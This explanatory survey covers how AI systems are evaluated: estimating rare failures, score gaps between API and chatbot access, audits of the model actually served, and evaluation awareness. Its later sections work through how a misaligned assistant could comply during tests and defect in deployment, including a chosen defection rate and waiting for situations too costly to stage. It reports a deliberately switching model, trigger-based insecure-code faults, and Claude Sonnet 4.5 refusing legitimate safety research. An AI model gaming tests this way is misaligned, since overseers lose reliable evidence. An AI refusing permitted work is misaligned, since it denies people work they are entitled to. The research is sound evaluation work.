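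*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from prompts and replies alone. The method splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, one prompt in ten might produce a reply above a certain length, and one in ten of those might produce a much longer one. Four such stages give an estimated probability of one in 10,000. The method estimated the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations.

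The method needs a behaviour that varies by degree. A reply can be slightly or far too long, but a refund command is either sent or not, so the shop would have to invent a score for how close the assistant came to sending it. Eshra and colleagues also generate their prompts by turning random numbers into tokens. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

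Searching for failures without tracking probabilities can show that a failure is possible, which may be all the shop needs to know if the failure is grave. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

Replaying ordinary conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that with about 700,000 sampled conversations they could detect any new kind of misbehaviour with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming that their audit notices everything that appears at least ten times. They accept that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in 10 million would probably not appear in a simulation of a million conversations.

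For rare and grave failures, Kaur recommends better searches rather than larger benchmarks. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would get a harmful result from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. In Kaur's example, equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure.

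The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a real evaluator would have to measure them. The shop could plant a fault, such as reading identity codes from the sent folder, in a copy of its assistant and count how many independent teams find it. If none do, their failure to find that fault in the real assistant is no evidence that it is absent.

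## Does the same model behave alike through an API and through a chatbot?

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to a model and collect the replies. Most of the public uses a chatbot website instead. Companies often use the same model name for both access surfaces, or routes to a model.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts through APIs and chatbots. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of their nine benchmarks, with 858 questions between them, covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The other three consisted of 200 difficult factual questions, 200 questions from a test of social bias called BBQ, and 100 pairs of posts based on a forum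 where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Between March and May 2026, each system answered every question five times through each interface.

### Ruling out ordinary causes

The API and the chatbot could give different results for reasons that have little to do with the interface. For example, a company may route some accounts to a different version of a model. Wang and colleagues therefore used a single network, kept to one subscription type per company, and spread the five trials over several accounts. They also turned off memory and chat history and started each trial with a new browser profile to prevent personalisation.

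They also switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they began every Gemini prompt, through both the API and the chatbot, with an instruction not to search. Because companies update models without notice, the software waited until every session was ready and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. It typed the prompts instead of pasting them, because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. Before grading, it converted the website's replies to plain text.

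Wang and colleagues write in the main text that every question began a new chat, but in an appendix they write that the BBQ questions shared a conversation. When they repeated BBQ with separate chats for two systems, the website scores hardly changed, so the inconsistency probably matters little.

In another check, Claude Sonnet scored about 84% on BBQ from each of three website accounts. In the main runs, it scored 93.1% on the website and 94.6% through the API. Whatever the cause, the gap of about 9 points between the two sets of website runs was much larger than the 1.5-point gap between the website and the API.

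### The size of the gap

All seven systems were more accurate through the API than on the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are either both right or both wrong, was also higher on average through the API, at 96.9% compared with 94.8% on the website.

In the table, each gap is the API figure minus the website figure, in percentage points. The last two columns give scores through the API and on the website, in that order.

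| System | Accuracy gap | Agreement gap | Bias test (BBQ) | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | 91.5%, 93.9% | 67.6%, 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | 92.8%, 90.8% | 84.8%, 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 88.7%, 84.0% | 72.6%, 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 94.6%, 93.1% | 77.0%, 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 97.1%, 93.7% | 79.2%, 68.1% |
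| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | 94.0%, 91.0% | 85.8%, 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | 94.2%, 91.3% | 86.6%, 78.8% |

A BBQ question describes a short scene and offers two people or groups as answers, along with "not enough information". A model that relies on stereotypes may pick a person even when the scene doesn't give enough information to answer. Six systems did worse on the website than through the API, but GPT 5.3 Instant did better.

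The sycophancy test pairs each forum post, whose writer the forum judged to be in the right, with a reversed version, whose writer is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer in both. Six systems failed more often on the website, by 8 to 28 points. Without these results, the overall average would fall to about 2.3 points.

Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference between the API and the website. The API did better in 40 of these, and the website in the other two, both with GPT 5.3 Instant. The largest gap outside the sycophancy test was on WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website, where its agreement between runs also fell to 77.5%.

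### Rankings and model versions

Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems separately through the API and on the website. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.52 over nine benchmarks. On WinoGrande, for example, Claude Sonnet scored five points higher than Claude Haiku through the API but slightly lower on the website.

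The correlation depended a lot on how widely the systems' scores were spread. It was 0.96 for the factual questions, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 for a test of academic subjects on which all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. When scores are that close, two sets of runs through the same API might also produce different rankings. The low correlations are therefore a better reason to distrust small differences on leaderboards than to think that strong and weak models trade places on the website.

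Wang and colleagues also compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4, with its reasoning turned off, both through the API. Ignoring direction, their scores differed by 4.5 points on average, about the same as the gap between surfaces for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The choice of surface can therefore change scores as much as the choice between these two models. But this doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that changing surface can lower performance as much as going back a full model version, because the older model scored higher on eight of the nine benchmarks.

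### What the API settings explain

If an API user could reproduce the website's behaviour by changing a few settings, API tests would still be a good substitute for testing the website. The most obvious setting is the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's message. Wang and colleagues took publicly circulating versions of the websites' system prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date, and added them to the API prompts for five systems.

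Agreement between runs then fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the website's level, so hidden instructions may explain much of the difference in consistency. They don't explain the gaps in accuracy for individual systems on individual benchmarks. The paper's text gives the average gap, ignoring direction, as 6.5 points before the change and 6.4 after. The 45 results in its table average 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, but the gap barely changed by either calculation.

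In the table, the system prompts reduce the average gap from 3.4 points to about 0.5 if positive and negative gaps can cancel, but this average is misleading because the prompts lowered scores in the wrong places. GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88% to 63% on a sentence-completion test where the website scored 91%. On the sycophancy test, the added prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its website score but moved Claude Opus further away. GPT 5.4 Thinking's 19-point gap on WinoGrande shrank by little more than a point.

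Wang and colleagues then varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, testing four models on two benchmarks, BBQ and the sentence-completion test. This had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Changing how much the model reasons before it answers had a significant effect in one combination, where scores varied by 2.2 points. These trials left out WinoGrande and the sycophancy test, which had the largest gaps, so there could still be an effect on those two.

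Wang and colleagues matched each website model to the closest API model they could identify from the companies' documentation, but they could not confirm that the two used the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing two different models. This is a serious weakness for explaining why the scores differ, but it matters less for judging whether an API score predicts what website users get, because those users receive whatever the website runs.

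### Two surfaces without an order

The theory of interfaces explains why even a perfect set of API results could fail to determine how the website behaves. Wang and colleagues do not use this theory, and applying it requires deciding where the system ends. If the system is the language model alone, its context includes the hidden instructions, the routing software and any filter that changes a reply before the user sees it.

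Embedding the API in the website would require a website context that reproduces each API test. But an API user can send a prompt with no system prompt, and a website user cannot remove the company's instructions. Embedding the website in the API would require an API context for everything that happens on the website, including layers that outsiders can neither see nor copy. An outside evaluator therefore cannot establish that either surface is finer than the other.

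Without an embedding, neither passes nor failures carry over automatically. A model might reveal a card number through the API, while a filter on the website removes it every time. Or the model might have instructions to use a warm tone on the website and flatter users there in a way that no API test would show.

A developer might still argue that API tests cover the worst case because the website only adds protection. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Dual Standards*. They put 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the website and the API, and asked a language model to judge how far each reply held back or filtered information. It classed 18% of website replies as moderated for each product, compared with 9% of API replies for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. A separate classifier gave much higher rates, 82% on the websites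 and 58% through the APIs, but it also found more moderation on the websites. The human and automated judges often disagreed about individual replies, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The sycophancy results contradict the argument. Six of the seven systems were more likely to agree with the user on the website than through the API. More filtering of sensitive topics does not make a website safer in every respect, so an evaluator would have to defend the worst-case assumption separately for each kind of failure.

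### Gaps that change direction

Other comparisons suggest that the gap between API and chatbot scores isn't stable enough for evaluators to correct API scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ with web search off. The website was 2.8 points less accurate than the API, though the difference was only borderline significant. Wang and colleagues had found the website 2.5 points more accurate for the same model and benchmark. Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, while Wang and colleagues used business accounts, and the two teams sampled different questions. Either difference might explain the reversal. An evaluator who used the gap from one study to estimate website accuracy from the API score in the other would have adjusted the score in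 the wrong direction.

Web search can also reverse the gap. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the API scored 88.5% and the website 85.9% without search. With search on, the API fell to 80.6% and the website only to 84.4%. Of all the web pages that either one cited for a question, both cited only about 4%.

Encarnación and colleagues ran each prompt three times on each surface, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from ordinary randomness. On BBQ without search, two API runs gave different answers 8.9% of the time, two website runs 10% of the time, and one run from each 13% of the time. So the surface has an effect, but most of the disagreement would have occurred without changing it.

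Long conversations can magnify the difference. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. The simulated user held 14 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and 14 with GPT-5 through the API, and the same number with each through the chatbot. Research assistants scored every reply for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

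GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored 2.0 and 2.3 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A researcher who used only the API would have concluded that the new model cut harmful behaviour to less than a sixth of its old level, but in ChatGPT it fell only to a little under a third.

### Do gaps of this size matter for safety?

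A difference of three or four points can change the order of a leaderboard because the leading models are often closer together than that. A safety claim usually sets a limit on how often something bad happens, so a gap matters only if it could push the rate over that limit. If a shop can tolerate wrong answers to 20% of product questions and its assistant gets 8% wrong in tests, a gap of four points would raise the rate to at most 12%, which is still within the limit.

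In the sycophancy results, Claude Haiku sided with both writers in 27% of pairs through the API and in 56% on the website. A report based on the API would have put this failure at about half its rate among website users. The gap also means that the total variation distance between the two surfaces is at least about 28 points for these pairs of replies. An approximate match that loose can't guarantee anything about a failure that should happen less than once in a thousand conversations.

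None of these studies measured failures that rare. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 BBQ replies per system and surface, which is too few to compare rates of one in 10,000. The general scores do not help either, because a model's score on school mathematics is weak evidence of how often it gives dangerous advice. These studies therefore give a reason to distrust API results on rare failures, but they do not estimate how large the error is.

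### Is the served model the tested one?

The API can also serve something other than the model researchers tested. Many companies sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. To save money, a company may quantise the weights, which means storing each number with less precision. It may also retrain the model slightly or make a mistake in the software that runs it.

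Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes. The auditor runs the original weights and the company's API on the same prompts, several times each, and compares the two sets of completions. Let $x$ and $x'$ be completions from the original model and $y$ and $y'$ completions from the API, all for the same prompt. Let $k$ count the positions at which two completions have the same token. The measure of difference is

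$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If the two distributions are the same, completions from different sources match as often as completions from the same source, so $D$ is zero. To find out how large $D$ might be by chance, the auditor can pool the completions, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate $D$.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 API endpoints at nine companies, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. At 11 of the endpoints, the output differed from that of Meta's weights, even though the test allowed for one common reduction in precision. Some of these endpoints differed from the original about as much as a different model would have.

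Different models can have a small $D$, because $D$ compares each position separately. Suppose one assistant writes either "granted, paid" or "declined, unpaid", each half of the time, and another writes either "granted, unpaid" or "declined, paid", each half of the time. In each position, both assistants use each word with the same frequency, so $D$ is zero, even though the second assistant pays only the customers it declines. Gao and colleagues chose this measure because it needs few samples. Other measures can in principle detect any difference but may need far more data.

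Later audits show that detecting a quantised model depends on the method. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from the text of the originals. The classifiers' accuracy was between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues could often detect quantisation because their test compares many completions of the same prompt, whereas a classifier judges one text at a time. But when Cai and colleagues tried Gao's test on smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. They found that the token probabilities some APIs report are more reliable than text alone, but many companies do not provide them. A dishonest company could also answer suspected audit questions with the genuine model.

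*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduces the calls to one per prompt, so an audit can look more like ordinary use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao's test to unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. At one reseller, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on mathematics and science tests. According to the paper, passing does not certify a reseller, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

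These audits show that quantisation changes what a model writes, but they don't show whether the change makes the model less safe. Gao and colleagues compared $D$ with differences in accuracy on a programming test and found only a moderate correlation. A company could therefore change a model's wording a lot and its failure rate very little, or the reverse. If the shop rents a quantised version of its model, it needs to repeat its safety tests on that version.

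These tests also cannot show whether the API and the website in the study by Wang and colleagues used the same weights, because the website's hidden instructions would change the distribution of replies even if the weights were identical.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI described one of its endpoints as pointing to the version of GPT-5 then in use in ChatGPT. In tests through that endpoint in August 2025, harmful behaviour scored about ten times as high as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same opening prompts and automatic grader in October, helpful behaviour scored higher. An evaluator who relied on the August result would have been wrong in October, even through the same interface.

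### Testing the product

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends testing the finished system, meaning the model and everything built around it, such as document search, filters and tools. In one example, similar to the refund assistant, a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with tools may pay out the wrong refund.

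Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reach the system the same way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory, while keeping the tests away from live services. It says they should also check whether an agent did what it claims to have done. When they find a fault, they should examine the parts separately, because a data leak in a tool call needs a different fix from one in the final message.

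The guide gives an API as an example of how users might reach a system. Testing through an API suits a shop that builds its assistant on a model's API, as long as the tests go through the shop's own prompts, filters and tools, but it would not suit someone who wants to know how ChatGPT treats people on its website.

Testing the finished product avoids the need for an embedding between two surfaces, but Singapore AISI acknowledges that results for different systems are then hard to compare, whereas a benchmark through an API lets researchers compare many models under similar conditions. The guide suggests comparing a system with its earlier versions, with similar systems or with human performance, rather than setting a universal pass mark. For failures that are unacceptable however rare, it asks evaluators to repair and retest until none appear, and it also recommends monitoring after release.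 To monitor its chatbot, the shop could keep a fixed set of refund conversations and run them through the live product's own access surface whenever the model, prompts or tools change, and at regular intervals in case the provider changes the model without saying so.

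## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

Suppose the shop keeps running its fixed set of refund conversations through the live assistant. After a few updates the assistant might recognise them, perhaps because old transcripts ended up in its training data. It could then follow the shop's rules in those conversations, treat real customers differently, and still pass the regular checks.

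The coarse interfaces discussed so far caused problems by hiding things from the evaluator. An interface can also give the system information. Test contexts often contain things that real ones lack, such as customers who never misspell a word or a payment service that always responds in the same fraction of a second, so the choice of interface becomes an input to the system. A system whose behaviour depends on such signs has evaluation awareness, though many researchers use the term more loosely for the ability to recognise a test.

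A system can detect a test and behave differently without being conscious or even having a plan. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recall that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. In another example, researchers evolving digital organisms tried to prevent fast replication by checking the replication rate in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

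### Hypotheses that no test can separate

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats testing as an identification problem, where an evaluator has several hypotheses about a system and wants the evidence to single one out. An evaluation regime $E$ is a finite test procedure, such as a benchmark, and $\mathcal{H}_E$ is the finite set of conversations that can occur in it. A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how the system would behave in every possible conversation, inside or outside the regime.

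The awareness signal $Z$ is anything the system can observe that is correlated with the regime. It may be a sentence announcing a test or a slight regularity in formatting, and it doesn't have to identify the regime with certainty. Under hypothesis $\theta$, the system takes action $a$ after history $h$ and signal $z$ with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$$

The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that gives the same probability to all the data the regime can produce. The theorem has three assumptions:

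- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The hypotheses include systems that react to the signal.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on $\mathcal{H}_E$ but differ elsewhere.

No test in the regime can therefore distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any test conversation is a product of the evaluator's probabilities for its messages and the system's probabilities for its replies, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so every possible set of results is equally likely under both, and the two systems pass equally often whatever the pass mark.

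### What awareness adds

This conclusion already follows from the transfer criterion, as it did for P and Q, neither of which reacts to signs of a test. The proof of the theorem requires only two hypotheses that agree on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and differ elsewhere, and it never uses the assumption that some systems react to the signal.

If a system can tell that it is being tested, the usual remedy of adding more tests can fail. When an assistant gives in the third time a customer asks, the shop can find the fault by testing longer conversations. But suppose the assistant misbehaves in ordinary conversations, and only when it sees no sign of a test. The shop could run every possible conversation a thousand times and never see the fault, as long as each run contained the sign. In terms of embeddings, $e$ sends each test to a context that contains the sign. The shop might therefore find the fault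 with a single test that lacks the sign, but not with more tests that contain it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but they are present only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids lava everywhere, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%, which means the conditional agent failed in almost every layout without guardrails. Including a few such layouts in the tests would have exposed it.

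An agent that simply relied on the guardrails to find its way would also do well in the tests and badly afterwards. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility, as opposed to strategic dependence, where the system uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different settings. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from test results alone, but the difference doesn't affect whether a pass carries over.

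The strength of the signal limits how much a system can exploit it. If the system's actions depend on the regime only through the signal, and tests and deployment are equally likely, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

where $V$ is the total variation between its behaviour in the two settings and $I(Z;R)$ measures, in units called nats, how much the signal reveals about the setting. A cue that allows a correct guess 57% of the time is worth about 0.01 nats and permits a gap of up to 14 percentage points. Like the limit based on a classifier's accuracy, this one depends on a quantity that nobody can measure exactly.

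### A model built to switch

To show that such pairs exist among real language models, Santos-Grueiro built a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, that behaves differently depending on whether its system prompt announces a test or deployment. The model answers with one of two labels, which stand for declining and complying, so the experiment involved no harmful content. On new requests, it chose the intended label every time under both announcements. An evaluator who used only the test announcement would have seen it decline every request.

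The model had learned to switch its behaviour in response to particular phrases much more than to the idea of a test. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements, the model chose the intended label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of them. It declined in 458 of the 1,440 cases where a paraphrase announced a test, and complied in only one of the 1,440 where a paraphrase announced deployment.

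This result proves that one set of weights can contain both behaviours and that a whole regime of tests can miss one of them. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model. Santos-Grueiro argues that because standard training methods were enough to produce one, evaluators can't count on training to favour simpler, unconditional behaviour. But the training in this case rewarded the switch directly. A developer who wants a model to behave well everywhere doesn't do that on purpose, and we can only find out whether it happens by accident by studying ordinary models.

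If developers train models against the failures their tests reveal, the failures that survive are more likely to be ones that appear only outside tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this point about ever harder adversarial testing and tries a different remedy. The method trains a model so that a simple classifier can no longer tell from the model's internal activity whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro tried it on two open models with three deliberately created faults: flattering certain users, writing insecure code after a trigger, and leaking memorised data.

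The training reduced all three faults without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the classifier could still detect the signal after the behaviour had improved, and in others the fault came back as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes test-dependent behaviour harder to maintain but can't guarantee its absence.

### Playing against the evaluator

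A system that pursues a goal might behave in tests in whatever way serves that goal. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what an evaluator could still learn. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no deliberately insecure code, releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one has the goal of getting insecure code into real use. Writing insecure code counts as defecting.

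If a misaligned assistant defected 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 tests would almost certainly catch it. Its chance of passing them all would be $0.99^{1000}$, so a pass would lower the odds that an assistant was misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that could always tell when it was being tested would comply in every test and defect in every real use, so a pass would be no evidence that an assistant was aligned.

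Suppose next that the tests are perfectly realistic. The assistant must then choose a single probability $p$ of defecting that applies everywhere. If it gains one point for each defection in real use and nothing otherwise, it maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

The assistant's best choice is $p = 1/1001$, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it defects about 10 times in real use. A company that put the probability of misalignment at 50% before testing would still have to put it at about 27% after a clean result. Raising the number of tests to 10,000 would leave the 37% almost unchanged, because the assistant would defect more rarely, but it would cut the expected number of defections after release from 10 to one.

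Few tests are perfectly realistic, so Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually can't tell whether it is being tested or deployed but occasionally sees decisive evidence. If tests often contain such evidence and deployment doesn't, its absence suggests deployment. The assistant may then defect whenever nothing looks suspicious, and more tests give the company more chances to catch it. If only deployment contains such evidence, the assistant can comply until it sees proof that a use is real, so it never defects in a test and adding tests doesn't help catch it.

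Waiting for proof of deployment can be the system's better plan even when such proof is rare. In the model, if a company runs 1,000 tests and the system can never recognise them as tests, waiting is better once at least one in 1,001 deployed uses is recognisable as deployment. With 10,000 tests, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000. The table compares the cases for 1,000 tests.

| A misaligned assistant that | Chance that the tests catch it | Average defections in 10,000 uses, if released |
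|---|---|---|
| defects 1% of the time regardless | over 99.99% | 100 |
| can never tell tests from real use | 63% | 10 |
| sees proof of real use in 1% of uses, never in tests | 0% | 100 |
| can always tell | 0% | 10,000 |

These results all assume that the company notices every defection during the tests. If the assistant can do some harm that looks like honest work or an honest mistake, its best plan never includes full compliance, even when the tests are realistic. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as predictions about real systems. The model is most useful for checking arguments of the form "it passed, so it's safe", because the company has to state which row of the table it believes applies.

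### Situations that cost too much to stage

The case in which a system can recognise deployment is especially worrying for powerful systems, because important work tends to come with a lot of evidence that it is real. A system doesn't need to find a flaw in a test to conclude that its work is real. It can estimate what resources it would have taken to fake the situation and whether any evaluator would have used that much.

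Suppose a stranger messages an assistant, claims to own a shop, and offers it control of the shop's bank account. Such a message is easy to write, so a strategic assistant would treat it as a test and behave well. Now suppose the assistant has run the shop's finances for a year. The bank statements match the orders, couriers confirm deliveries on their own websites, and suppliers remember old disputes. To fake this, an evaluator would have to keep thousands of details consistent with one another and with everything else the assistant knows, while the assistant would need to find only a few contradictions. The same applies to an AI that helps a laboratory build its next model and has access to years of research data.

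So an AI could behave well by default and misbehave only when given an opportunity that would be too expensive to stage as a test. If it is powerful enough to be useful, people will probably give it such an opportunity eventually, since high-stakes work usually requires a lot of real information. Withholding that information only during tests would make real use easier to recognise. For example, an assistant that has internet access in deployment but never in tests can treat a working connection as proof that it is deployed. Withholding the information in both settings would avoid this, but the assistant could then do much less.

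This argument applies only to a capable system with harmful goals that is patient enough to wait, and it gives no reason to think that any existing system is like that. An evaluator can also make a realistic test easier to stage by pausing the system while preparing the next piece of the scene, going back to an earlier point if the system notices a contradiction, and having other AI systems write most of the details. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether AI will do more to help people build realistic tests or to help systems detect them.

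Evaluators can also use real details instead of inventing them. A laboratory testing whether a model would sabotage its research can use its own projects, which an outsider would have to fabricate at great expense. But evaluators still have to isolate the test from the outside world. If the shop replays an old refund request, for example, the assistant must not see a bank statement from the following week that shows the refund was paid.

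### Real tasks on a test bench

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute investigated how realistic tests can be at present. They built a test bench that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with another language model playing the user and making up the results of tool calls. They also took records of the institute's staff using the real Claude Code, extracted the task from each, and ran it on the bench. The two sets of sessions therefore contained the same kinds of work and differed mainly in whether the surroundings were real.

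Souly and colleagues then showed three Claude models one session from each set and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The same bench was much easier to recognise when it ran the scenarios the institute cared about. In these, a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and helps with safety research, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. Each scenario gives it opportunities to do the job badly on purpose. The models could usually tell these sessions from the staff's ordinary work, and often gave the high stakes and sensitive subject as reasons.

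Souly and colleagues conclude that they have mostly removed the signs of testing that come from the environment, but not those that come from the task, which may be unavoidable when models rarely face such tasks in real use. They argue that the remaining signs matter less than they seem to, because a model that suspects a test whenever it sees a certain kind of request will also suspect one when a real user makes that request, and should behave as it did in the test. Ivanov, who builds similar tests, also regards suspicion during deployment as an acceptable by-product. The argument works as long as nothing else in the real situation shows the model that it is real. There is reason to doubt this for the most important tasks, because they are hard to stage.

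The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, including GPT-5. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but every flag in the sample that people checked was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that it won't be noticed.

Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview, often declined to help with the safety research at all. Sonnet 4.5 also did this outside the tests, where it twice declined to help the institute's staff with real work. One of those requests was to help edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would report that they were in deployment.

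The study also shows why counting how often a model mentions tests is a poor measure of its ability to recognise them. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the sabotage scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

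### Tests built from real conversations

Replaying real conversations removes signs of testing from the task as well as the environment, because the requests come from actual users. Williams and colleagues checked whether their replays looked like tests to GPT-5.2, which had also written the replies. They also used automatic monitors to search its reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated and for broader thoughts about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it.

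| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly pursues a goal, and tests for reward hacking check whether it finds ways to score well without doing the task. On all three measures, the replays were far closer to real use than either kind of test. The replays and real use also had similar numbers of false alarms. In real conversations, these seemed to come largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

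Despite the matching rates, a model might still be able to tell replays from real use. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious cues, and a replay has subtler ones. For example, a different model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, and a new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. A detector that looked for this mismatch might do better.

Replays also cover only situations that came up in past use. If last year's assistant had no email tool, replaying its conversations can't show whether a new assistant would misuse one. Williams and colleagues caution that old conversations may not reveal the risks of new abilities. Rare and dangerous situations are missing too. Replays are therefore most useful for testing behaviour in ordinary use, where staged tests are weakest, and evaluators still need staged tests for situations that haven't arisen yet.

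### Recognising a test and acting on it

A system can recognise a test without changing what it does. A cashier who spots a mystery shopper may serve them like any other customer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this evaluation invariance and quotes Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Under that document, Claude may mention that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real.

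The invariance requirement from the discussion of hyperproperties is that a system act the same with and without signs of a test. If every system in the admissible class met it, recognisable tests would do no harm. Current models don't fully meet it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

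The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an automated audit in which a judge used readings of the model's internal activity to score each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect a belief about being tested to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the widely available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with extra safeguards, so the figure matters to the general public too.

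The 43% covers audit transcripts, so it doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in everyday use. It also doesn't show how awareness changes the model's behaviour, which is what an evaluator most needs to know. The main complaint in cheema's post is that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. The audit is too optimistic if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too pessimistic if the model takes more risks because it believes nothing is real.

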